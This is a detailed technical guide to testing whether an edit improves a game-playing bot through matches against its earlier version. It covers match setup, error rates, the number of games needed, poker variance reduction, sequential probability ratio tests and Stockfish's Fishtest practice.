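The agent should decide how to count unusual endings before it sees any results, or it may excuse losses. A draw counts as half a win. If a crash or timeout would also happen in the real arena, the bot that caused it loses. If the test set-up caused it, the agent should cancel both games of the pair, fix the set-up and replay both games.

The official penalty for a failed start may be harsher than a test script's. In CodeClash, a bot that fails the check before a round forfeits the entire round if its opponent passes. A test that counts a failed start as one lost game out of 1,000 would greatly understate that penalty.

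The match setup also includes rules for ending games early. Fishtest's command ends a game as a loss for an engine that has rated its own position at least six pawns down for three moves in a row. *Proper Engine Testing* suggests switching off such rules for engines below 1200 Elo, presumably because their position ratings are unreliable.

For every game, including those that crash, the agent should save the hashes of both versions, the seed, the seats, the result, the reason the game ended and the longest time each bot took to move. Without these details, nobody can reconstruct the pairs or work out why one side kept losing on time.

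### Play a version against its own copy

*Proper Engine Testing* makes a match between two copies of the same version the first one to run. The agent puts one copy in the place of the new version and the other in the place of the old, and leaves everything else as it will be in the real match. Over 1,000 independent games without draws, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so the result should be within about 3 points of 50% in 19 cases out of 20. Pairing and draws both narrow this range.

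If both copies are deterministic and both games in each pair begin from the same state, the check is much stricter, because every pair must split exactly. Laskos found that the variance of a pair was zero when identical Stockfish engines searched a fixed number of positions. Under these conditions, a single pair that one copy wins outright proves that something differs between the two sides.

If the gap is larger than chance allows, the agent should repeat the check with new seeds, since a fair set-up will fail it about once in 20 tries. If the gap persists, the likely faults are:

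- The seats never swap, or the script credits wins to a seat and not to the version sitting in it.
- The copies have different time limits, memory, compiler settings or shares of the processor.
- One copy can read saved data, such as a table of good openings, that the other can't find.
- Both copies use the same files or network port, so one interferes with the other or answers for it.
- The script scores a crash, a draw or an unreadable result in favour of one side.
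- Many of the games are repeats, so the sample is much smaller than it looks.

When two copies of the same bot play each other, a result near 50% rules out only large faults in the match setup. A check that allows 3 percentage points either way is too weak if the agent hopes to detect an improvement of 1 point, so the copies should play at least as many games as the two versions will play in the real match. The check also misses faults that affect only the edited code.

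Some faults come and go between batches of games. In the forum thread *An objective test process for the rest of us?*, a chess programmer recalled 26-game matches on a computer cluster that ended 2–24, 24–2 and 13–13. If the engines were equal and the games independent, a score as lopsided as 24–2 would occur about once in 100,000 matches, and draws would make it rarer still. The games within each match probably had something in common, such as a malfunctioning machine, although the programmer took the results as normal variation in short matches. Fishtest looks for such machines with a chi-squared test, which flags any whose results differ too much from the rest, according to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*.

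### When the old version crashes or runs out of time

Suppose the new version wins 560 of 1,000 games, but in 80 of those wins the old version ran out of time. If those timeouts would also have happened in the real arena, the wins count, and the edit may have fixed a serious fault. If the test machine caused the timeouts, nobody knows who would have won those 80 games. The new version could have won anywhere from 480 to 560 games without them, so the match doesn't show that it is ahead.

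Deleting the 80 games could bias the result, because timeouts tend to happen in long or complicated games, where one version may be stronger. The agent should rerun the affected pairs under the real arena's time limit with less load on the machine. If the timeouts disappear, the set-up caused them.

This has happened on Fishtest. *Running Fastchess* reports that engines lost many games on time on some Windows machines that ran Linux through WSL2, a compatibility layer. The likely cause was a faulty WSL2 patch that made some systems stop responding, and users had to install a newer version.

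A test set-up can also fail to enforce its own limits. A June 2026 change to Stockfish's test code, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260609-1738* (2026), fixed a timeout that left the program waiting after it expired. That code ran software checks, not matches, but a match script could have the same bug. An agent can test for it by entering a bot that deliberately exceeds the time limit and checking that it loses.

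The opposite problem is a fault that appears only in real competition. Stockfish lost a game on time at TCEC, a major competition for chess engines, because reading endgame tables was slow there and the engine checked its clock too rarely. The February 2025 change fixed this by checking the clock more often. The developers noted that the fault could not occur on Fishtest. In 136,832 games there, the fixed version scored 35,625 wins to the old version's 35,518. Those games were good evidence that the fix did no harm elsewhere, but to show that it worked, a tester would have to recreate the slow table access.

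## How many games are needed

Even in a fair match, two equally strong bots will rarely win exactly the same number of games, so an agent needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### The error in a win rate

Count each game as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and suppose the new version wins with probability p. Its average score is then p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, its average squared score is also p, so the variance of one game is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent games add up, which gives np(1 − p) for the number of wins in n games. Dividing the number of wins by n divides the variance by n², and the square root is the standard error used earlier to compare opponents:

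standard error of the win rate = √(p(1 − p)/n)

When a bot wins about half its games, the standard error of its measured win rate is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of independent games, so halving the error takes four times as many games. The error is about 16 percentage points after 10 games, 5 after 100 and 1.6 after 1,000.

Goodman and colleagues prove that the formula needs no correction when the new version's chance of winning varies by map, such as 90% on one and 30% on another. Each game still ends in a win or a loss, so the variance depends only on the chance of a win averaged over all maps. The proof assumes a freshly drawn map or seed for every game. It covers only wins and losses, so an agent that records points or chips has to measure the variance from its own data.

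### Seven wins out of ten

Ten games between equally strong bots have 1,024 equally likely sequences of results, and the new version wins at least seven games in 176 of them. An edit that has no effect will therefore score 7–3 or better 17% of the time, and 8–2 or better 5.5% of the time. Over 100 games, an equally strong new version wins 60 or more about 3% of the time.

These percentages show how often equal bots would produce such a score. The probability that the edit is useless also depends on how often the agent's edits help. If they almost never help, many of the agent's 60–40 wins will be luck.

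A *confidence interval* is often more informative, because it gives the range of true win rates that fit the result. A method that produces 95% intervals will capture the true win rate in about 95% of matches. The simplest version adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for short matches, and for 7–3 it gives 42% to 98%. Wilson's formula is better. For an observed win rate p̂ and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

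(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Chance of this or better from equal bots | 95% interval for the true win rate | Same interval in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–3 | 17% | 40% to 89% | −73 to +367 |
| 60–40 | 3% | 50.2% to 69.1% | +1 to +139 |
| 600–400 | under one in a billion | 57% to 63% | +48 to +92 |

A 7–3 win is consistent with anything from a clear regression to a very large improvement. The 60–40 win is borderline because its interval barely excludes 50%, and the more conservative exact binomial interval starts at 49.7%. Neither result is enough to estimate the size of the improvement well.

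The same caution applies to published tables. CodeClash ran only 10 tournaments between each pair of models in each arena, so one model's 7–3 lead over another in Halite would be very weak evidence that it plays better. The overall ranking is much more reliable because it pools 1,680 tournaments. CodeClash checked that ranking by bootstrapping, or refitting the ratings many times on resampled or simulated results, and more than 98% of pairwise orderings agreed.

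### The size of improvement a test can find

A test can pass an edit that doesn't help or reject one that does. Its *power* is the probability that it passes an edit that improves the bot by a given amount.

Suppose the agent will accept a 5% chance of passing an edit that leaves the bot's strength unchanged. Only a high score counts as a pass, so this is a one-sided test, and the score needed is

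pass mark = ½ + 1.645 × 0.5/√n

If the new version's true win rate is p, its score will exceed p − 0.842 standard errors 80% of the time. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the pass mark:

p − 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = ½ + 0.8225/√n

Solving for n gives

n = ((0.8225 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − ½))²

The table assumes independent games and no draws.

| True win rate of the new version | Elo gain | Games needed | Score needed to pass |
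|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 37 | 63.5% |
| 60% | 70 | 153 | 56.6% |
| 55% | 35 | 620 | 53.3% |
| 52% | 14 | 3,900 | 51.3% |
| 51% | 7 | 15,500 | 50.7% |

For small improvements, the number of games needed is roughly 750,000 divided by the square of the Elo gain, so an improvement half as large needs four times as many games. Pairing games on the same map can reduce the number needed in proportion to the reduction in variance.

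An agent that wants a quick test might run 100 games, in which an edit needs 59 wins to pass. An edit with a true win rate of 60% passes 62% of the time. At 55% it passes only 24% of the time, and at 52% about 10%. Failing this test is therefore very weak evidence against an edit that was likely to help only a little.

An edit with a true win rate of 55% must score at least 59% to pass a 100-game test, so whenever it passes, the match overstates its gain by at least four percentage points. If an agent records "+9%" in its notes after such a match, later matches will probably show a smaller gain.

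The agent has to choose the number of games before the match starts. If it watches the score and stops as soon as the new version passes, the chance of a false pass will be well above 5%, unless it uses a sequential test designed for repeated checks.

### Draws

With a draw worth half a point, the average squared score is the win rate minus a quarter of the share of draws. If s is the win rate and d the share of games drawn, the variance of one game is therefore

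s(1 − s) − d/4

For a match with 520 wins, 60 draws and 420 losses, accounting for draws lowers the standard error from 1.57 to 1.52 percentage points, which hardly matters. But when half the games are draws and the score is near 50%, the variance is half what it would be without draws.

Frequent draws make a given win rate easier to confirm, but they also tend to pull the win rate towards 50%, so whether the agent can play fewer games depends on what the edit does. Suppose half of all games are draws. If the new version still scores 55% overall, about 310 games are enough instead of 620. If it wins 55% of only the games that have a winner, its overall win rate is 52.5%, and the agent needs about 1,240 games.

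### The bot that wins 52% of games

Even an improvement of two percentage points matters a great deal in an arena that decides each round by 1,000 games.

A bot that wins 52% of single games will win 520 games of a 1,000-game round on average. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48), or 15.8 games, so the 500-game mark is about 1.27 standard deviations below the average. The bot wins the round 89% of the time, ties 1% and loses 10%. At 51% it would win about 73% of rounds, and at 53% about 97%. A lead of 14 Elo points in single games becomes a lead of about 380 points in rounds. The weaker bot has almost no chance of winning a 15-round tournament.

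Yet proving that lead takes about 3,900 test games. If the agent tests the edit with 1,000 games, as many as the arena uses, the new version needs 527 wins to pass and will get them only about a third of the time, even though it is good enough to win nearly nine rounds in ten.

The two standards differ because the arena has to name a winner, so any lead is enough, whereas a test with a 5% false-pass rate requires a lead that luck would rarely produce. An agent that must submit one of two versions is more like the arena, because it also has to choose. If it picks the version that won more of 1,000 games, it will choose the 52% version about 90% of the time. With 100 games, it would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

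Picking the version with more wins is sensible when an edit is about as likely to help as to hurt and the agent can't run more games. If most of the agent's edits make the bot worse, it should keep the old version when the results are inconclusive. The agent should also record in its notes that the choice was a guess. Otherwise, a later round may build on an unconfirmed improvement.

### What a small budget can show

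The agent should start by timing a few games, because it may have time to run more than it thinks. On four processor cores, 3,900 games take 33 minutes at two seconds a game, but almost a week at ten minutes a game.

If the budget is fixed, it is more useful to start with the number of games and calculate the smallest improvement they can reliably detect. With 80% power, 20 games can detect a true win rate of about 76%, 100 games about 62% and 1,000 games about 54%. Twenty games are therefore enough to show that a rewrite has greatly improved the bot, but they are nearly useless for comparing two values of a penalty.

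Suppose the new version wins 52 of 100 games. The 95% interval for its win rate runs from 42% to 62%, so the edit could have weakened the bot by more than 50 Elo points. The agent can report that it found no evidence of harm, but it can't conclude that the edit was harmless, because a 100-game match would often miss a moderate regression.

To make the stronger claim, the agent has to decide in advance how large a drop in win rate it could tolerate, then play enough games to rule out anything worse. If the two versions are equal, ruling out a win rate of 45% or lower takes about 620 games at the same standards as before, and ruling out 49% or lower takes about 15,500. These numbers match those in the table because ruling out a given drop takes as many games as detecting an equal gain.

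Stockfish's test of a fix for checking its clock too rarely gives convincing evidence that the fix did little or no harm. The 136,832 games and their pair scores give a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to +0.17 percentage points for the change in win rate. The fix therefore almost certainly lowered Stockfish's rating by less than one Elo point, if at all. Most agents don't need that many games, and few could run them.

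If a replay has already confirmed a fix, "no evidence of harm" can be enough, because the match is only needed to detect serious damage elsewhere. An adjusted penalty has no such independent support, so a score of 52–48 gives the agent little evidence about whether the change helped.

Rare faults need a separate calculation. If the bot crashes in a fraction c of games, the chance of seeing no crash in n games is (1 − c)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives c ≈ 3/n, so 100 games without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of up to about 3%. In an arena where a crash loses one game, a 3% crash rate would lower the bot's win rate against an equal opponent by about 1.5 percentage points.

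### Catan agents judged on five games

*Agents of Change* (2025) shows the uses and limits of very small samples. It had language models improve their own players for the board game Catan. One system, PromptEvolver, rewrote the instructions for a language model that played the game, and another, AgentEvolver, rewrote the player's code. The systems evaluated each revision over 5 games, mainly against a fixed bot called AlphaBeta, and each player played 10 games in the final comparison.

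PromptEvolver's player calls a language model during the game, which makes games slow and expensive, but estimating its win rate takes as many games as it would for an ordinary bot. No version won more than one of its 10 final games. The 95% interval for the win rate is 2% to 40% after one win in ten and 0% to 28% after none, so the win counts can't distinguish the versions. Win counts were even less useful during development, because a player that wins 10% of its games will win none of five about 59% of the time.

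Average victory points, of which a player needs 10 to win, contain more information. The table compares PromptEvolver with the basic player that used the same model.

| Model | Basic player | After PromptEvolver | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 4.4 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3% |

Claude 3.7's gain of 3.5 points is larger than the noise, and the average scores are enough to show this. Players start with two settlements worth a point each, and the game ends at 10 points, so scores lie between 2 and 10. If the average score is m, the variance is at most (m − 2)(10 − m). Even if both players' scores had the largest possible variance, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, or about half the gain.

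GPT-4o's gain, by contrast, comes mostly from one game. Its improved player scored 10 of its 44 points in its only win and averaged 3.8 in the other nine games, barely above the basic player's 3.6. That one high score also makes the standard error at least 0.6 points, too large for a gain of 0.8 to count as evidence. Mistral Large's gain was one victory point in total over ten games.

AgentEvolver's player averaged 6.1 points with Claude 3.7, 2.4 more than the basic player. That gain exceeds the noise if single-game scores have a standard deviation below about 3 points, which seems likely. Its gains with the other two models were below one point and probably do not exceed the noise.

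Playing only five games per revision caused problems well before the final comparison. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points from game to game (an assumed figure), the difference between two five-game averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Any single revision that helped by less than about 2 points would then be hard to detect. *Agents of Change* reports that the game's randomness made it hard for PromptEvolver to see how the player responded to new instructions.

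A later version of the paper describes HexMachina, which writes a compiled Catan player and so avoids calling a language model every turn. The player won 54% of its games against AlphaBeta. Reliably detecting a lead of that size would take about 960 games, which is practical for compiled code but would have been very expensive for the earlier systems.

### Poker and other games with large swings

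Win counts are especially uninformative in poker. A bot can win most hands and still lose money if it wins many small pots and loses a few huge ones. Counting which bot finishes ahead after a fixed number of hands avoids this problem, but a few deals may decide the winner.

Poker programmers measure win rates in *big blinds* per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.05 a hand, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). The results of individual hands vary much more than that. In *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), a program played itself for a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and the standard deviation was 13 big blinds (26 chips) a hand.

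Over 100 hands, the better bot therefore leads by 5 big blinds on average, with a standard deviation of 130. If the totals follow a bell curve, it finishes a 100-hand match ahead only 51.5% of the time. Showing that it is better by counting match wins would take about 655,000 hands. Averaging the chip margins would take about 417,000, because the average also uses the size of each win or loss.

Burch and colleagues give a real example of the difficulty. In 2015, a poker program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was only borderline statistically significant. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error over 80,000 hands is 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands, so Claudico's loss was about two standard errors.

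Chip margins are suitable only if the arena scores bots by chips. If it counts match wins, a bot could take more chips on average but win fewer matches, for example by losing often and winning by large margins. The agent can still use chip margins to find promising edits, but it should confirm those edits by measuring match wins.

#### Playing each deal twice

The Annual Computer Poker Competition also scores its duplicate deals by chip margin. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* gives a bot's score as the chips it won minus the chips its opponent won from the same seat with the same cards, averaged over the two seats.

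*OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, plays a whole block of hands, then swaps seats and repeats the block. A bot that learns about its opponent during play should have its memory cleared before the repeat, or it will start the second block with knowledge it lacked in the first.

Duplicate deals can't remove all the luck, because the bots may bet differently. One may fold before a card that would have given it a big pot, while the other stays in and wins.

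#### Subtracting the luck

A more powerful method estimates how much luck each player had and subtracts it. The agent needs a *value function*, a formula or program that estimates how many chips a position is worth. Each time the dealer turns over a card, the correction compares the position's value after that card with its average value over all the cards that could have come:

adjusted result = chips won − Σ (value after the card − average value over possible cards)

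Suppose a bot wins 50 chips. Its position was worth 10 chips on average before the last card and 40 after it. The 30-chip increase was luck, so the adjusted result is 20 chips.

The correction averages zero over all possible cards for any value function that the agent chose independently of the hands being scored. A poor value function therefore leaves more noise in the result but doesn't favour either bot. This method, which corrects only for the cards, is called MIVAT.

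Burch and colleagues' AIVAT adds two refinements that require knowing how at least one player chooses its actions. Strong poker bots randomise their bets, so AIVAT also subtracts the luck in those choices. It then averages over all the private cards the known player could have held, weighted by how likely that player would have been to act the same way with each. The opponent can't see those cards, so it would have behaved the same way whichever ones the player held.

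An agent testing its own bot is well placed to use this method because it has the code of both versions. If the bot never randomises, its choices involve no luck to subtract, but the other corrections still apply.

The table shows the reductions in published tests. The last column is the square of the reduction in noise.

| Test | Noise before | Noise after | Equivalent number of raw hands for each adjusted hand |
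|---|---|---|---|
| Burch and colleagues, cards only | 26.0 chips a hand | 21.3 | 1.5 |
| Burch and colleagues, full AIVAT, equal players | 26.0 chips a hand | 8.1 | 10 |
| Burch and colleagues, full AIVAT, stronger opponent | 26.3 chips a hand | 8.3 | 10 |

At this rate, the 417,000 hands needed to prove a lead of 5 big blinds per 100 fall to about 41,000.

In Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker, AIVAT had a nearly perfect value function and removed more than 99% of the standard deviation when the program played itself. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, it removed between 48% and 75%, depending on whose strategy it used. Using both players' strategies worked slightly worse than using only the stronger player's, probably because the value function estimated values for self-play and fitted the random player badly.

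The saving can also vary with how people measure it. GTO Wizard's public service lets programs play against its strong poker bot and scores them with AIVAT. Provost and colleagues say this reduces the number of hands needed tenfold, while *PokerSkill* (2026) gives a figure of about thirtyfold for the same service, so 5,000 hands would be worth about 150,000 without AIVAT. An agent can measure the saving for its own bots by dividing the raw variance by the adjusted variance.

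Even adjusted scores can fail to show which of two close competitors is better. Provost and colleagues had language models play 5,000 hands each against the GTO Wizard bot. GPT-5.3 lost 16 ± 3 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 ± 3.7. The gap of 1.8 is less than half its standard error of 4.8. Detecting a real gap of that size would take about 43 times as many hands for each model, and GPT-5.4's first 5,000 cost $1,915. A bot that doesn't call a language model avoids that expense, so playing more hands is often the simplest solution for an agent that can generate them quickly.

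The agent can also make a simple correction that needs no value function. Once both bots have bet all their chips, they have no decisions left, so the agent can replace the actual result with the average over all possible remaining cards. This removes the luck from some of the largest pots without introducing bias.

#### Fix the value function first

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, show both what these corrections can do and how an agent could misuse them. They analyzed 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus played against human professionals. In raw chips, Pluribus lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. Using AIVAT, Pluribus's developers had estimated a win of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. The correction changed the result from a loss to a win and reduced the number of hands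 needed for the same standard error by a factor of about 12.

Kim and Sandholm then fitted a value function to the same hands they were scoring, to make the adjusted results as consistent as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By choosing other value functions, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that each player had won, and also that each had lost.

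They also tried to reduce the noise without access to Pluribus's action probabilities. An older method of fitting the value function reduced the standard error only from 8.8 to 8.5. Their own value function, trained on 1,000 hands at a time and scored on hands outside that sample, raised it to 9.9. Giving less weight to hands whose values were uncertain lowered it to 7.5. They describe this as a 43% saving in hands, but that is relative to their own unweighted estimate. Compared with counting chips, the saving is about 27%. The weighting can also introduce some bias.

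An agent that writes its own value function and then adjusts it until the new version wins makes the first of these mistakes, perhaps without noticing. It should freeze the value function and both bots before the first hand of the test.

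## Stopping early without fooling oneself

A match of fixed length often continues long after it is clear which version is better. If the new version has lost 80 of its first 100 games, the agent gains little from playing another 900. But stopping a match because of its score changes how often the test is wrong, so the agent needs a stopping rule that accounts for this.

### Looking at the score too often

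Suppose an agent plans 1,000 games, checks the score after every 100 and accepts the edit as soon as the result looks significant. Each check is another chance for an edit that does nothing to pass by luck. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates how quickly the error rate rises with repeated checks. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it rises to about 8% with two equally spaced checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. For a one-sided test at the same level, where only a win by the new version counts, it rises to about 17% with ten checks.

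Checking more often raises the error rate. *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, a guide to comparing versions of a web page, gives a rate of 26.1% for an experiment checked after every observation. With no limit on the number of games, a useless edit is certain to pass eventually.

An agent can make this mistake without planning to. Suppose it wins 57 of 100 games, decides that the edit nearly passed, and plays 100 more. It has given the edit a second chance to pass, but it would not have run more games if the edit had clearly failed or had already passed.

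One remedy is to require stronger evidence at every check. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a calculation for medical trials with ten checks, in which a significance level of 1.07% at each check keeps the overall error rate at 5%. In a 1,000-game match checked every 100 games, the new version would need 63 wins to stop after the first 100 games. It would need 541 wins at the end, compared with 531 if the only check were at the end. McPherson also insisted that researchers fix the number and timing of the checks in advance.

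### The sequential probability ratio test

The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every game. It is most useful when games are expensive. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts it to testing AI agents themselves, because each trial can cost up to a dollar in API calls. For a bot without draws, it works as follows:

1. Choose two hypotheses about the new version's win rate, for example 50% (the edit does nothing) and 55% (the edit is worth having).
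2. After each game, divide the probability of the result under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first. A win gives 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 and a loss gives 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.
3. Add the natural logarithm of that number to a running total, the *log-likelihood ratio*. A win adds 0.095 and a loss subtracts 0.105.
4. Accept the edit if the total reaches the upper limit and reject it if the total reaches the lower one. Otherwise, play another game.

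If α is the acceptable chance of a false pass and β the acceptable chance of rejecting an edit that reaches 55%, the limits are

upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α))

With both error rates at 5%, the stopping thresholds are ln 19 and −ln 19, or ±2.94. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the total is 60 × 0.0953 − 40 × 0.1054 = 1.50, about half of what is needed to accept the edit. A bot that wins every game would reach the upper threshold after 31 games.

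This test remains valid under constant checking because any sequence of results that ends at the upper limit is at least 19 times as likely if the true win rate is 55% as if it is 50%. Those sequences together make up every way to pass, so the chance of passing at 50% is at most one nineteenth of the chance at 55%. The chance at 55% is about 95%, so the false-pass rate is at most about 5%, no matter when the match stops.

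The table shows how the 50%-against-55% test behaves at different true win rates. The averages don't account for the small amount by which the total overshoots a limit.

| True win rate | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | under 0.1% | 200 |
| 50% | 5% | 530 |
| 52% | 36% | 840 |
| 52.5% | 50% | 860 |
| 55% | 95% | 530 |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 200 |

A fixed-length test with the same two error rates takes about 1,080 games. (The 620 games calculated earlier for a 55% win rate allowed a 20% chance of missing the improvement.) When the true win rate is 50% or 55%, the sequential test takes half as many games as the fixed-length test on average, though about 9% of sequential tests still run past 1,080 games. The saving is larger for very good and very bad edits.

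The agent can use the total to judge which hypothesis fits better, but the score at the moment of stopping is a poor estimate of how much the bot improved. For instance, a new version with a true win rate of 55% still needs 120 wins, or 60%, to pass at 200 games. If the size of the gain matters, the agent should measure it in a fresh match of fixed length.

### Draws and paired games

With draws or paired games, the hypotheses about the win rate no longer settle how likely each result is. Stockfish's Fishtest uses a *generalized* SPRT, which estimates the missing probabilities from the games themselves. An agent can use a good approximation. If m pairs give an average of x̄ points with variance s², and the hypotheses are win rates p₀ and p₁, then

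log-likelihood ratio ≈ 2m(p₁ − p₀)(x̄ − p₀ − p₁)/s²

The limits stay the same. The agent should play at least a few dozen pairs before using the formula, because the variance estimate is unreliable at first. For example, if the first five pairs all split evenly, the estimate is zero and the formula fails.

Fishtest also states its hypotheses in *normalized Elo*, which measures a gain relative to the noise in the results. Near 50%, if σ is the standard deviation of a pair's score divided by √2,

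normalized Elo ≈ 347 × (win rate − ½)/σ

Without draws or correlation between paired games, σ is 0.5 and normalized Elo equals ordinary Elo. When results are less noisy, the same improvement in win rate takes fewer games to detect, so it counts as more normalized Elo. The average length of a test therefore depends only on where the true gain lies relative to the two hypotheses, whatever the draw rate.

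### How Stockfish decides what to keep

Stockfish's testing system, Fishtest, is the most thoroughly documented case of improving a program by playing it against its earlier versions. It has run since 2013 and played more than ten billion games. Anyone can copy Stockfish's code, change it and submit the change for testing, as Stockfish's *Get involved* explains. Volunteers' computers download and compile the current and changed versions, then play them against each other. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, each computer reports its results every eight games. The Stockfish server adds up the results and stops the test when it reaches a limit.

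With this division of labour, the person who wants the change to pass doesn't decide when to stop the test. Under Stockfish's instructions, contributors must never stop a standard test themselves unless they find a critical bug very early. Each test should cover a single idea, and a change that passes still needs review before it is merged.

A standard change has to pass two tests, the first giving each engine 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the second 60 seconds plus 0.6. The short games reject most changes with little computing time, and the long ones check whether the gain persists when the engine has more time. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses below, in normalized Elo, and Stockfish's 2026 tests still use them.

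| Purpose | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Show a gain | 0 against 2 | 0.5 against 2.5 |
| Show that a simplification does no real harm | −1.75 against 0.25 | −1.75 against 0.25 |

These are tiny differences. In a typical recent test, 2 normalized points equal about 1 ordinary Elo point, or 0.15 percentage points of win rate. The first test takes about 160,000 games on average if a change is worth exactly 0 or 2 normalized points, and about 260,000 if it is worth 1.

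Actual tests vary widely around those averages. The next table gives results of tests for a gain, from commits listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025), *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) and *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026).

| Change | Games played | Wins–losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned search, short games | 108,320 | 27,616–27,719 | Fail |
| Retuned search, long games | 43,272 | 11,117–10,788 | Pass |
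| More pruning, short games | 89,472 | 23,291–22,895 | Pass |
| More pruning, long games | 95,880 | 24,537–24,098 | Pass |
| Faster memory access, short games | 480,448 | 124,828–123,878 | Pass |

The retuned search was merged although it failed the short test. Its developer argued that the change was neutral in short games and became more valuable with more thinking time. That is plausible, and long games are closer to the conditions in major competitions. But allowing a second chance weakens the procedure. A change worth nothing at either speed passes the short test 5% of the time and the long one about 1.2%, because the long test's hypotheses are higher. Such a change has a 0.06% chance of passing both tests, but about a 1.2% chance of being accepted if a failed short test doesn't count.

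An agent that uses quick games to filter edits should decide beforehand whether failing them rules an edit out. If it expects an edit to help only at the arena's full time limit, it should skip the quick games and test at that limit.

#### How many changes pass

For version 15, released in 2022, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, about 1.5%. Volunteers played roughly a billion games in the preceding year.

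The second test matters a great deal because so few changes are good. If all 13,000 had been worthless, a single test with today's short-game limits would still have passed about 650 of them, and requiring both tests would have reduced that to about eight. An agent whose edits rarely help faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A second match on fresh seeds removes most of its false passes and takes little extra computation.

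AI-written changes have gone through the same process. In August 2025, a chess programmer reported in the forum thread *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?* that language models had produced roughly 500 candidate changes. The programmer screened them on another test system and submitted the successful ones to Fishtest by hand. A few of this much smaller group passed Fishtest's short test, and one later passed the long test too. The models date from mid-2025, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

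#### Checks against older releases

Stockfish also sometimes plays its current version against a fixed older release. These matches are called regression tests, but according to the FAQ, they are meant to measure progress, since few harmful changes get past the other tests. The forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) reports that two of these tests in late 2025 showed gains of about 45 and 40 Elo points, each to within 1.3 points, up from 32 and 29 in the previous round. Stockfish 19 came out in September 2026, up to 44 points ahead of version 18.

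When a change passes its match, the gain recorded for it tends to be too high. The total gain over an old release is therefore typically smaller than the sum of the recorded gains, and an agent that adds them up will overestimate its progress.

Still, comparing the current version with the older release provides a check that the individual tests can't. If most accepted changes had passed by luck, the current version would not be 40 points stronger. An agent can run the same check by saving its bot after about every ten accepted edits and playing the latest version against the saved one, with the number of games fixed in advance.

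### Edits that only have to do no harm

An edit that simplifies the bot by removing code is worth keeping even if the bot plays no better, so it shouldn't have to show a gain. Fishtest's limits for such edits treat a loss of 1.75 normalized points as the hypothesis to reject. An edit that doesn't affect playing strength passes each of these tests about 90% of the time, compared with 5% under the first test's limits for a gain. An edit that weakens the bot by 1.75 points passes each one 5% of the time.

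The more lenient limits can pass a version that lost more games than it won. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) reports the long test of an August 2026 change to how Stockfish searches for checkmates. The new version won 65,927 games and lost 65,943 out of 253,488, with a log-likelihood ratio of 2.95, just enough to pass. Scored against the hypotheses of 0 and 2, the same games would give about −4.4, a clear failure. Both verdicts are reasonable because the tests compare different hypotheses, and the games are strong evidence against both a loss of 1.75 points and a gain of 2.

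A programmer who can decide after seeing the result whether the match was testing for a gain or for the absence of harm can therefore get almost any change accepted. Stockfish requires prior approval to use the lenient limits for bug fixes and other special cases. An agent has nobody to ask, so it should write down its choice before the match. It should test for the absence of harm only when the edit has some other benefit, such as simpler code or a fix that a replay has already confirmed.

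The lenient test can also let a bot get worse in small steps. A simplification that weakens the bot by 0.5 points passes about 68% of the time, and 20 that pass would make the bot 10 points weaker. The periodic match against an older version is the best protection against this.

### Hypotheses that don't fit the edit

In *SPRT and margin of error*, Kaufman described a test that seemed absurdly slow. The chess engine Komodo, looking eight half-moves ahead, played a copy of itself that looked only seven ahead. The stronger side had 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws before the test declared it better. It had scored 72%, counting draws as half a win, which is a lead of about 162 Elo points. By the usual calculation, that lead was more than seven times the margin needed for 95% confidence.

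The test used Stockfish's hypotheses at the time, −1.5 and +4.5 points on an older rating scale. A 72% win rate is extremely unlikely under either hypothesis, and only slightly less so under the second, so each win adds only 0.017 to the total, ignoring draws and treating the limits as ordinary Elo. A bot with a true win rate of 72% would need about 395 games on average to pass. With hypotheses of 0 and +100 points, it would need about 35.

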